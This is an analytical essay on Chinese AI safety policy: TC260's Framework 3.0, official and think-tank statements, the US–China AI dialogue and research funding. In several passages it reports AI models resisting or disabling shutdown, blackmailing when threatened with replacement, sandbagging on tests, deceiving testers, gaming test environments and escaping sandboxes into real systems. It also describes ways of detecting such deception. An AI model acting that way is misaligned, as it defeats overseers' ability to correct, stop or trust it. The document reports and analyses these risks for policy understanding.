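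Circuit breakers were the first remedy in the series that fitted the scenario, but they are easier to recommend than to implement. Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. A circuit breaker would therefore have to be somewhere the model couldn't reach, and how to guarantee that for an agent with access to many systems is a research problem.

### From a future scenario to reported incidents

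In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which can then do the same job faster. TC260 adds that people should be watchful about whether the technology will outpace their ability to foresee and control it. This warning is mild given the claim before it, but the 2024 version contained neither.

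The change in the risk list is bigger. Item 2.1.1(d) covers models that depart from expected behaviour, which TC260 classes as an inherent risk, along with hallucination and unreliable safeguards. It lists things a model may do to finish a task: break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The item does not mention self-awareness. A tester could observe every behaviour it lists, so engineers could start writing tests for them now.

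A box below the item describes reported incidents without naming a company or a model. Besides the models that resisted shutdown, TC260 mentions some that recognised a test and then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems. This probably refers to the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face in July 2026. If so, the incident appeared in a Chinese policy document about two months after it made the news. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to operate and interrupt, and makes safety tests less trustworthy.

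TC260 raises the same concern under network security, warning that an agent with a legitimate task might form the intention to attack another system, and carry out the attack, without anyone asking it to. Framework 1.0 covered only people who use AI for cyberattacks.

We would expect this specificity if the concern were sincere, particularly because the document also instructs Chinese developers. But a competent hedger would also write this way after a summer of incidents. The evidence in the first box is second-hand, as TC260 attributes it to industry reports and cites no Chinese experiment there. If the committee had drawn on a large domestic research programme, it would probably have had some results of its own to mention.

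Page counts give a rough idea of what TC260 emphasizes. The technical countermeasures take up about six pages of the Chinese text, and only about one of those pages covers derivative risks, the group that includes AI escaping human control. The appendix on managing the risks of agents is nine pages long. It may be longer simply because practical advice was available, since an agent with too many permissions can already cause damage in any company that installs it.

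Some small edits to the principles point towards greater concern. In 2024, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. The 2026 version of that list adds risks to human survival and development. The opening statement of principles also drops a 2024 clause on safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests, and adds one on catastrophic risks.

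### Development, chips and the organisation in Shanghai

Framework 1.0 already made innovation the first task, and TC260's English version reads "Prioritize the innovative development of AI". That wording stayed when the new material on loss of control was added. Because it didn't change, it is poor evidence that officials have become more or less worried. It does fit Sheehan and Singer's 2025 judgement that China was giving development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

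The complaint about export controls is just as old. In both 2024 and 2026, TC260's list of AI's inherent risks included certain countries' use of export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. An embargo is a serious problem for a Chinese laboratory rather than a flaw in the technology, but it is on the list because *anquan* is a broad term. Framework 1.0 also instructs Chinese companies to obey export controls when they supply models abroad.

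The passages on international cooperation have changed along with China's foreign policy. In 2024 TC260 supported a new AI institution within the United Nations framework and proposed studying an alliance on AI safety governance that would give developing countries a stronger voice. By 2026 it was praising WAICO as an authoritative and open platform. WAICO's founding agreement was only two months old at the time, so TC260's engineers are unlikely to have reached this view independently.

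In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and that nobody can repair every copy afterwards. It also criticises closed models, which include the leading American ones, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms. Chinese companies have made open-source models a selling point, so the criticism of them gives foreign governments an argument against Chinese products. A purely promotional text would probably have left that criticism out, and its inclusion is evidence that the drafters were trying to describe real risks.

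These passages suggest that several people with different purposes wrote the Framework. A diplomat could have written the sentence on WAICO, but not the item on models that deliberately underperform. Quoting only one of these passages makes the Framework look more like propaganda, or more like a laboratory's safety policy, than it is.

### Who reads the Framework

Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 wasn't mainly for foreigners. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and a week later Chinese diplomats at the UN General Assembly promoted a different AI initiative. The first edition had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. Xinhua reports that TC260 launched Framework 3.0 at the opening ceremony of the same event in 2026. Nine pages of that edition are instructions for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

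There is evidence that the frameworks also address a foreign audience. In the CAC's announcement of Framework 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, an official of the national computer emergency response centre hopes the framework will advance cooperation between countries. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, also presented it as a way to advance international cooperation, writing for English-speaking readers of the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The Framework 3.0 file contains 48 pages in Chinese, followed by a complete English version of 82 pages.

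The English version seems to have been prepared without great care. In the table of contents, "management" is misspelled, and the same Chinese term for derivative risks is translated as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. If foreign governments had been the main readers, somebody would probably have checked the contents page. An English version also takes little effort to produce, so its existence is weak evidence of the Chinese drafters' priorities.

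Explanations for Chinese audiences are a better test. On 17 September 2026, three days after the release, China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) carried a state television news report on the new edition's main points. In it, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China needed more regular testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, as well as better coordination on data security and personal information. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how companies would assess themselves while third parties and regulators checked the results, and praised China's help for developing countries.

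The report does not mention loss of control, even though Xinhua names both men's employers among the organisations that drafted Framework 3.0. On the day of the release, The Straits Times carried a Reuters article about how China was preparing for AI to escape human control, so foreign readers and Chinese viewers got very different ideas of what mattered. Diplomatic positioning would produce this difference, but so would ordinary news judgement, because Chinese companies want to know what they will have to do and foreign readers want to know whether China shares a fear already in the headlines.

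A state television interview programme came closer to the subject a day earlier. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said that TC260 had singled out agents and robots because what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world. Wen also said that companies should care about the document, even though it has no legal force, because regulators can use it to judge them and customers may trust companies that follow it. If he is right, the passages on model behaviour put some pressure on Chinese developers, though far less than a binding test would.

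### The several meanings of losing control

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is nearly as ambiguous as *anquan*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), compiled by researchers at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in the Chinese literature. In general use, according to the paper, it can mean that a person or machine no longer works according to the rules or to human wishes, or that people can no longer steer it. The term would therefore cover ordinary malfunctions, such as a factory robot with a broken sensor.

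TC260 uses the term in several of these ways. Framework 1.0 describes both AI that tries to take over and a loss of control that results from misuse or outside attacks on systems such as self-driving cars. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage of Framework 2.0 in which people lose control of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, which is a frontier risk of the misuse kind. In Framework 3.0, an item on robots describes how a single out-of-control machine could disrupt a whole warehouse or production line.

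A researcher who counted *shikong* in each edition might therefore mistake TC260's addition of a section on robots for growing fear of rogue AI. Changes in the passages' content are more reliable evidence than a word count, and they show a real trend towards describing models that work against the people in charge of them.

### What leaders and ministries tell their own officials

At a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025, Xi told members that the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that TC260 later put into principle 1.5. Much of the official summary is about self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software.

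The session is good evidence that the Party's top leaders were considering AI risk in a meeting held for domestic purposes, but weaker evidence of which risks concerned them. Xi said he wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, a slogan that Sheehan interprets as a demand for national control of the technology. The measures Xi listed would suit fraud or fake videos as well as a model that resists shutdown.

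The Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), published in October 2025, are similarly general. They call for AI to spread through the whole economy and lead a change in how scientists do research, and for better laws, policies and ethical rules on AI. A separate passage on national security lists AI, along with biology, space and the deep sea, among about ten emerging fields in which China should build up its capabilities. Neither passage is about models escaping control.

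For research priorities, the vagueness of the recommendations matters more than the detail in the Framework, because the recommendations are the document closest to funding decisions. The Framework has the clearest language on loss of control, but it provides no funding. Officials can justify many projects with a phrase as broad as "national security capabilities". Those could include work on loss of control, but the recommendations don't tell a ministry to fund it.

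State security minister Chen Yixin's essay on AI risk came out on 13 September 2026, the day before Framework 3.0. The essay begins with political security and dwells on hostile forces. It describes a danger that comes from foreign powers, while in Framework 3.0 the danger can also come from the model itself.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises an earlier essay by Chen, from 2025, in which he said that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way states govern society. He wanted better risk assessment to keep such technologies "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia took this slogan as a sign that he was worried about losing control of AI. That reads too much into the slogan, because officials have long used the same words about dependence on foreign suppliers. When Chen wrote at greater length in 2026, most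 of his examples were about enemies.

Chinese officials said a lot about AI risk in early 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers January to March, and its topics include AI safety in national security policy and frontier risks in plans for technical standards. Officials' interest was real but spread over many kinds of risk.

The CAC has gone further than the Ministry of State Security. On 10 September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the dangers of AI in biology, two of the main frontier risks. Neither has much to do with the CAC's traditional work on content.

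In September 2026 Beijing was preparing for talks with Washington on AI and a meeting between Xi and President Trump. The CAC therefore had a reason to show that it took the same dangers seriously, which makes its motive harder to judge. The Framework is less open to this suspicion because TC260 publishes it every September, whether or not a summit is coming.

### Experts and officials at the same events

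Experts use frontier-risk language more freely than officials, sometimes at the same event. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the report warned of threats to human survival and of losing control as AI approached superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 experts from China and abroad contributed. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI. Concordia concluded that experts were driving this discussion and that the top leaders had not yet joined it.

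China's white paper on arms control came out in the same month, in Chinese and English. It was apparently the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention AI-driven risks. Concordia suggests the paper singled out chemicals because China had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemicals with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Officials may have chosen the risk because they had a diplomatic achievement to report. Among these texts, this is the clearest case of diplomacy shaping the language on risk.

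Some experts are writing for other Chinese experts. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a long article in a Chinese law journal that the State Council should have the power to suspend work on AI that threatens human existence. He had little to gain abroad from publishing there. But he also argued for early legislation, saying it would give China more influence over global rules. The article shows both concern about AI and ambition for China, and there is no reason to think that either is fake.

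### A medium-to-low priority

The think tank CAICT ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a report of 24 November 2025. It proposed ranking AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Severe harms that current systems are already likely to cause are high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are medium priority because they are common but less serious. Loss of control of AGI and AI becoming self-aware rank lower because, although the harm would be very severe, they are unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature.

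This ranking closely fits the idea of forward hedging, especially since CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But the ranking depends on the method. Near-term likelihood and technological maturity overlap, because a technology that doesn't exist yet will score low on both. A method that multiplied the size of a harm by its probability could easily rank a small chance of catastrophe above a near-certain leak of customer data.

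CAICT gives higher priority to cyber misuse than to alignment resistance and self-awareness, which it treats as frontier risks. In the same report, it published safety tests of 15 Chinese coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Non-experts obtained working attack code in almost a third of their attempts. The report has no comparable test results for alignment resistance or self-awareness. One of its examples of self-awareness was a conversation between AI agents in a non-human language, which is poor evidence of awareness.

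Jeffrey Ding translated the November CAICT report in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). He gives its length as 40 pages and Concordia gives 58, but both describe the same tests of 15 coding models with the same distribution of ratings. Ding's earlier issue, *ChinAI #343*, covers a different CAICT report. That one appears to be a slide version of a report that CAICT published in January 2026, since both contain the same figures from the news platform Jinri Toutiao on how many AI-generated posts it had blocked.

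The January report does not rank loss of control against other risks, and it makes the danger seem somewhat less remote. CAICT describes an American experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4, in a test where it faced being switched off, resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs. CAICT adds that research on superintelligence is moving from theory to early practice, and cites an October 2025 statement by scientists about the risks. Yet the report's closing passage places AI that might surpass human intelligence in the distant future. In the opening chapter, CAICT notes with apparent approval that international attention has moved from broad dangers to the practical ones that hold back industry.

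The January report relies on foreign research for its discussion of how to catch models that deceive their testers. CAICT recommends making it hard for a model to tell whether it is being tested, disguising checks as routine tasks and monitoring the model's written reasoning. The examples come from Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and other foreign organisations. This supports Martin Chorzempa's description of Chinese laboratories as fast followers. It also means that Chinese texts on the subject could be well informed without much Chinese research behind them.

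The November ranking may be out of date because CAICT wrote it before the Hugging Face and sandbox incidents of summer 2026, which weaken its argument that such problems are unlikely soon. A new ranking would be valuable evidence. If loss of control stayed at medium to low, it would be hard to argue that the institute was only waiting for a reason to raise it.

### What the texts ask researchers to do

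In Framework 1.0, TC260 called for research on explainability, meaning the ability to understand why an AI made a decision, and on how AI systems could correct their errors to prevent harm from unintended decisions. It also called for training top specialists in AI safety. Explainability research could help with loss of control, because a deceptive model is easier to catch if you can see how it reaches its answers. But a bank that has to explain why its software refused a loan also needs this research.

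TC260 calls for more research and development in only one of that edition's technical countermeasures. It concerns tools for testing AI-generated content, and its stated purpose is to defend against "cognitive warfare", the use of fake news and automated accounts to influence a population. TC260's clearest request for new technology in 2024 therefore addressed a problem close to content security.

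Two years later, Framework 3.0 promised in its opening principles to study shared norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese verb, *yanjiu* (研究), can mean scientific research, but officials also use it for considering a policy. Lawyers and diplomats could do this work without training or testing a model. CAICT's January report came closer to a technical agenda, calling for work on theory, algorithms and system design that would build safety into AI from the start.

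None of these calls includes a budget, a deadline or the name of a funding agency. The texts show that officials have paid more attention to loss of control since 2024, that their vocabulary has become more technical, and that they borrowed much of it from foreign research. They don't show how much China spends on the problem or how many scientists work on it.

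## How China uses the language in diplomacy

If China uses warnings about AI mainly as a tool of foreign policy, it should issue more of them when it wants something from other governments and fewer when they would oblige it to act. Its conduct from 2023 to early 2025 fits this pattern fairly well, but its conduct in 2026 fits less well because it kept talking to the United States about AI risk while the US was tightening its chip controls.

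### From Bletchley to Geneva

On 17 October 2023 the United States extended its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping presented his Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Beijing had planned the forum long before. But from the start, the initiative combined a call for human control over AI with a complaint about chips, opposing technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

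Two weeks later Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Wu also told the delegates that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI.

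The declaration was easy to sign because it limited nobody. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific text, agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China did not sign it. China did sign the broad statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to join. A hedging government would likewise accept general language and avoid anything close to a limit, but China may have had some other objection to the Seoul text.

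At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats talked about losing control of AI when others raised the subject, but chose to focus on access to the technology when they set the agenda. China's ambassador made his "runaway wild horse" speech in July 2023 at a Security Council debate that Britain had organised. A year later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by China on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity.

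The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted. In its official summary, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

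This is the best single piece of evidence for diplomatic positioning, but it has two weaknesses. Singer gives an American account of Chinese motives. The foreign ministry also normally runs formal talks with Washington, despite having little technical expertise, so the delegation partly reflects how Beijing organises its diplomacy. Still, a government with urgent technical questions would have had good reason to bring more people who could discuss them.

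### Two years of silence and a summit in Beijing

The Geneva talks apparently had one result, a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI's newsletter credits the talks for the agreement and adds that the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

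The nuclear promise is serious, but it concerns human control over launches, while the Framework's passages on disobedient models concern control over the models themselves. Humans could authorise every missile launch and still be unable to stop a deceptive model from attacking a power grid. Keeping the promise depends mostly on orders and procedures, and requires hardly any research into how models behave.

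The freeze ended when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments, but it gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said that both countries should "check brakes before setting off", which could cover a wider range of risks.

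Chinese experts had been asking for talks for months. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue at Davos in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. The essays that Concordia collected around the time of Trump's visit are better evidence, because Concordia considers them part of the domestic debate, while Zhao and Fu were speaking at international events.

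Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety tests, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that the two countries should assess together.

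The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, went further. Its researchers argued that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial emergencies, and cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast the technology was advancing. Four months later the minister of state security wrote mainly about hostile foreign forces, so people close to the security services evidently worry about more than he emphasised. The researchers also concluded that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective system of governance, which may be true but also flatters China.

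We can't tell from the May agreement whether Beijing returned to talks more because of the risks from AI or because it wanted better relations, since the danger and the diplomatic opportunity grew at the same time. Singer thinks both sides now recognise the most extreme risks, and cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on testing for them. But a government that wants a better relationship might agree to a dialogue on almost any subject, and relations were already improving more generally, with the leaders also discussing trade and investment at the same summit.

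Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18, which suggests limited urgency on at least one side. China had never confirmed his timetable, and there is no public explanation for the delay.

### Xi's speech and the founding of WAICO

Meanwhile, China was building its own forum, WAICO. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the World AI Conference in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the AI race. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A year later, Xi himself spoke at the conference, and 29 states founded the organisation.

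In his speech, Xi repeated the measures for keeping AI under human control that he had presented to the Politburo in April 2025. He therefore did not invent them for foreigners, and the speech contained little that his domestic audience hadn't already heard.

A president who launches an international organisation needs a problem that many countries share and an offer that they want. Losing control of AI can serve as the problem, and the offer is mostly access to technology, since few developing countries have the computers or specialists to study deceptive models. This fits well with Kendra Schaefer's view that China wants these countries to use its technology. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) likewise noted that Beijing was using open-source AI to court the rest of the world at the time of its first dialogue with the Trump administration.

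A sincerely worried government might also found an organisation like WAICO, but it would probably give it people who could test models, or money for research. A secretariat that mainly arranges conferences would suit a diplomatic purpose. Either way, WAICO's reach is limited. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), so American developers are unlikely to follow WAICO's decisions.

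### September 2026

In September 2026 Chinese officials seemed to take opposite positions on AI risk within days, and even on the same day.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 10 September | CAC | Flagged loss of control and the dangers of AI in biology |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Published an essay that began with political security and dwelt on hostile forces |
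| 14 September | TC260 | Issued Framework 3.0, with its reports of models that resist shutdown |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | Accused the advocates of a slowdown of fearmongering |
| 20 September | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Discussed AI with Bessent during trade talks in New York |
| 23–25 September | Xi Jinping | Visited Washington and said that AI must stay under human control |

Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, points out that the foreign ministry was reacting to the slowdown essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance. Chinese state media called the idea of a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee.

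Guo's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. He objected to the effect of such talk on international cooperation and did not claim that AI was safe. The events of 14 September also need not have been coordinated. TC260 must have written most of the Framework before Amodei's essay appeared, while Guo was responding to the news.

People who believe that Chinese concern is sincere have a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, which is that a government can fear a risk and still distrust whoever proposes the remedy. Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, so from Beijing it looked like a plan that could preserve the American lead. China would have had reason to reject it even if it greatly feared the risk.

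This reply explains why China would reject Amodei's package, but a frightened government should still be interested in a slowdown without the export controls. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If he was right, Chinese leaders didn't want a mutual slowdown either. His account is weak evidence, however, because he opposed a slowdown himself and it helped his case to say that China agreed. Some of the influential Chinese experts Sheehan and Zhuang spoke with were interested in slowing down, which is evidence against his claim, though those experts don't decide what China does.

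Diplomatic positioning explains Xi's language at the Washington summit better than it explains the language in the Framework. Worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), so Xi had to say something about it. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Xi seemed more measured by comparison, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported. Because Trump had already rejected new guardrails, Xi could recommend human control with little risk of having to negotiate the details.

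The summit's results fit forward hedging best. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House described the same two agreements but called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither agreement limits what anyone may build, and both could give China earlier notice of trouble. But this is weaker evidence for hedging than it appears, because the Chinese government could not have got limits from Trump even if it had badly wanted them.

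By 28 September, two weeks after the accusation of fearmongering, China was calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China had apparently never objected to discussing the risks with the United States, as long as it was negotiating with the government as an equal and not answering an American company.

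### The talks due in November

The meeting in New York on 20 September counted as the first round of the new dialogue. According to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, Bessent said afterwards that he hoped the two sides would come to share a view of the main AI risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors. So loss of control was on the American agenda as well. The two sides planned to meet again about two months later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting.

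The most detailed Chinese agenda for that round came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reported that people involved in the Chinese negotiations had found the time too short in September and wanted to move on to specifics in November. The account suggested that the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. Finally, it proposed giving China a full part in the discussion and letting more countries be heard.

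A reporting duty with deadlines and consequences would be a credible signal, because China would eventually have to tell its main rival that a Chinese model had escaped, or suffer embarrassment or worse if it hid the fact. China would also need people and methods to judge quickly how serious an incident was. This is one of the few ways the diplomacy could create demand for research at home. However, the account does not officially represent the government, and the agreement from Washington contained none of these details.

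Bessent described similar ambitions in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

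Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a more specific agreement. Bessent told an American broadcaster that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that neither Xi nor Bessent used in the other two accounts.

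It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Neither the Chinese summary nor Bessent's remarks mention a separate session or an exchange of testing methods. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 24 November commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The article's caption still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly, treated the leaders' conversation as the round, or postponed the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

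On the public evidence, the main results of six months of diplomacy were a general promise about human control, a military version that only the American side described, and an incident channel whose rules nobody has published. China could keep all three without funding any research on how models escape control. The exchange of testing methods would have been better evidence of a research priority, because China would have had to send people who do such tests.

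### Chips for safety

Many Americans suspect that China offers to cooperate on safety in order to get chips. In what Singer calls "chips for safety," the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. He reports that Washington rejected the idea in 2024, and he thinks it should do so again.

The organisation of the 2026 talks gives this suspicion some support. CCTV News reported the commerce ministry's announcement that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first AI dialogue within the established trade consultations. In the same round they discussed tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. Any follow-up will also go through the trade channel, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng is far more senior than the official who led the Chinese side in Geneva, but his field is the economy.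 A negotiator who handles chips, tariffs and AI safety together can easily trade one for another.

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke had warned against this in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), arguing that governments must keep the safety talks apart from their economic contest so that existential risks don't become bargaining chips. But the arrangement was not only China's doing. According to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), an American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the US trade representative were the main officials responsible for China.

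Later events are evidence against the suspicion that China offered safety cooperation mainly to get chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. If chips had been the main aim, this would have been the time to withdraw cooperation or publicly attach a condition to it. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. However, Xi might have raised it in private, and he had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including tariffs and Taiwan.

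China may also want American chips less than it did. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build up a domestic supply. They might still buy better chips if they could, but if China relies less on American chips, it has less reason to feign concern about AI in order to buy them.

### Safety as containment

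Beijing has the opposite suspicion, that Washington uses safety to hold China back. Thorbecke reports that before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a more careful version of the argument in May. She agreed that the two countries should cooperate on high-risk problems, including loss of control in autonomous systems. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and that security should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

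American behaviour has given Chinese officials grounds for this suspicion. Examples include Amodei's essay and Bessent's claim, a day after the Shenzhen summit, that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. Even Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is not neutral. A strict rule against releasing open-source models might be a good one, but it would hurt Chinese companies more than American companies that keep their best models closed.

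Fear of containment explains China's conduct in 2026 somewhat better than hope of getting chips. A government that wanted chips would have made its cooperation depend on them. One that feared containment would reject proposals from American companies and accept arrangements that bind both sides equally. Beijing did roughly this when it attacked Amodei's essay and agreed to the incident channel. Such a government could be sincerely worried about AI or merely careful about its status, so this conduct doesn't settle whether Beijing's worry is sincere.

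Cai's conditions would allow a fair amount of technical work. She lists incident reports, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, among the things to exchange on equal terms. China can take part as an equal only if it pays researchers to develop such methods.

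## Where public research money goes

Chinese public funders have paid for work on aligning models with human values, the weaknesses of AI agents, and how neural networks learn. But in a sample of funding calls from January 2024 to September 2026, no topic is about loss of control, deceptive models, or resistance to shutdown.

The sample covers five AI calls from the NSFC, a central government AI programme and the city of Shanghai, plus the topic list of one military laboratory. It leaves out the NSFC's yearly lists of key projects, most of MOST's research programmes, Shanghai's calls for 2026 and nearly all of Beijing's topics. These could include a call dedicated to frontier risk, so finding none in the sample is only moderate evidence that none exists.

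### How a topic gets into a funding call

Scientists, rather than officials, propose many of the NSFC's largest topics. The NSFC's *关于征集2027年度信息科学领域重大项目立项建议的通告* (2026), issued in August, invites proposals for the information science department's 2027 major projects. The lead proposer must be an active researcher of full professor's rank, and at most three people can sign a proposal. The department recommends the best proposals to a committee of experts, which votes on them. The department then writes the chosen topics into a guide, and research teams apply based on that guide.

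A topic with a published guide may still receive no funding. In 2024 the NSFC's information sciences department published ten major-project guides but planned to fund only six projects, at up to 15 million yuan each (*信息科学部重大项目指南*, 2024). The first guide was about keeping large satellite networks running when radiation and heat damage them.

Officials also have influence. The department weighs proposals against its development plans and priority fields, and the NSFC works under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, as it states in *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026). If a guide omits loss of control, readers can't tell from the guide alone whether the leadership didn't want it, the experts voted it down, or no senior scientist proposed it.

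The department can also set up smaller, faster special calls. Applicants to one in December 2024 had ten days to submit. They chose their own project titles and did not have to cover everything listed under a topic, so a team could study deceptive models under a much broader heading.

The smallest grants in these NSFC schemes are 500,000 yuan for a one-year project. Projects the NSFC funds jointly with companies run for four years and average 2.6 million yuan for a key project and 10 million for an integrated one. The NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026) says these projects should meet urgent industrial needs. Its first topic, for the state oil company CNPC, is about plastics.

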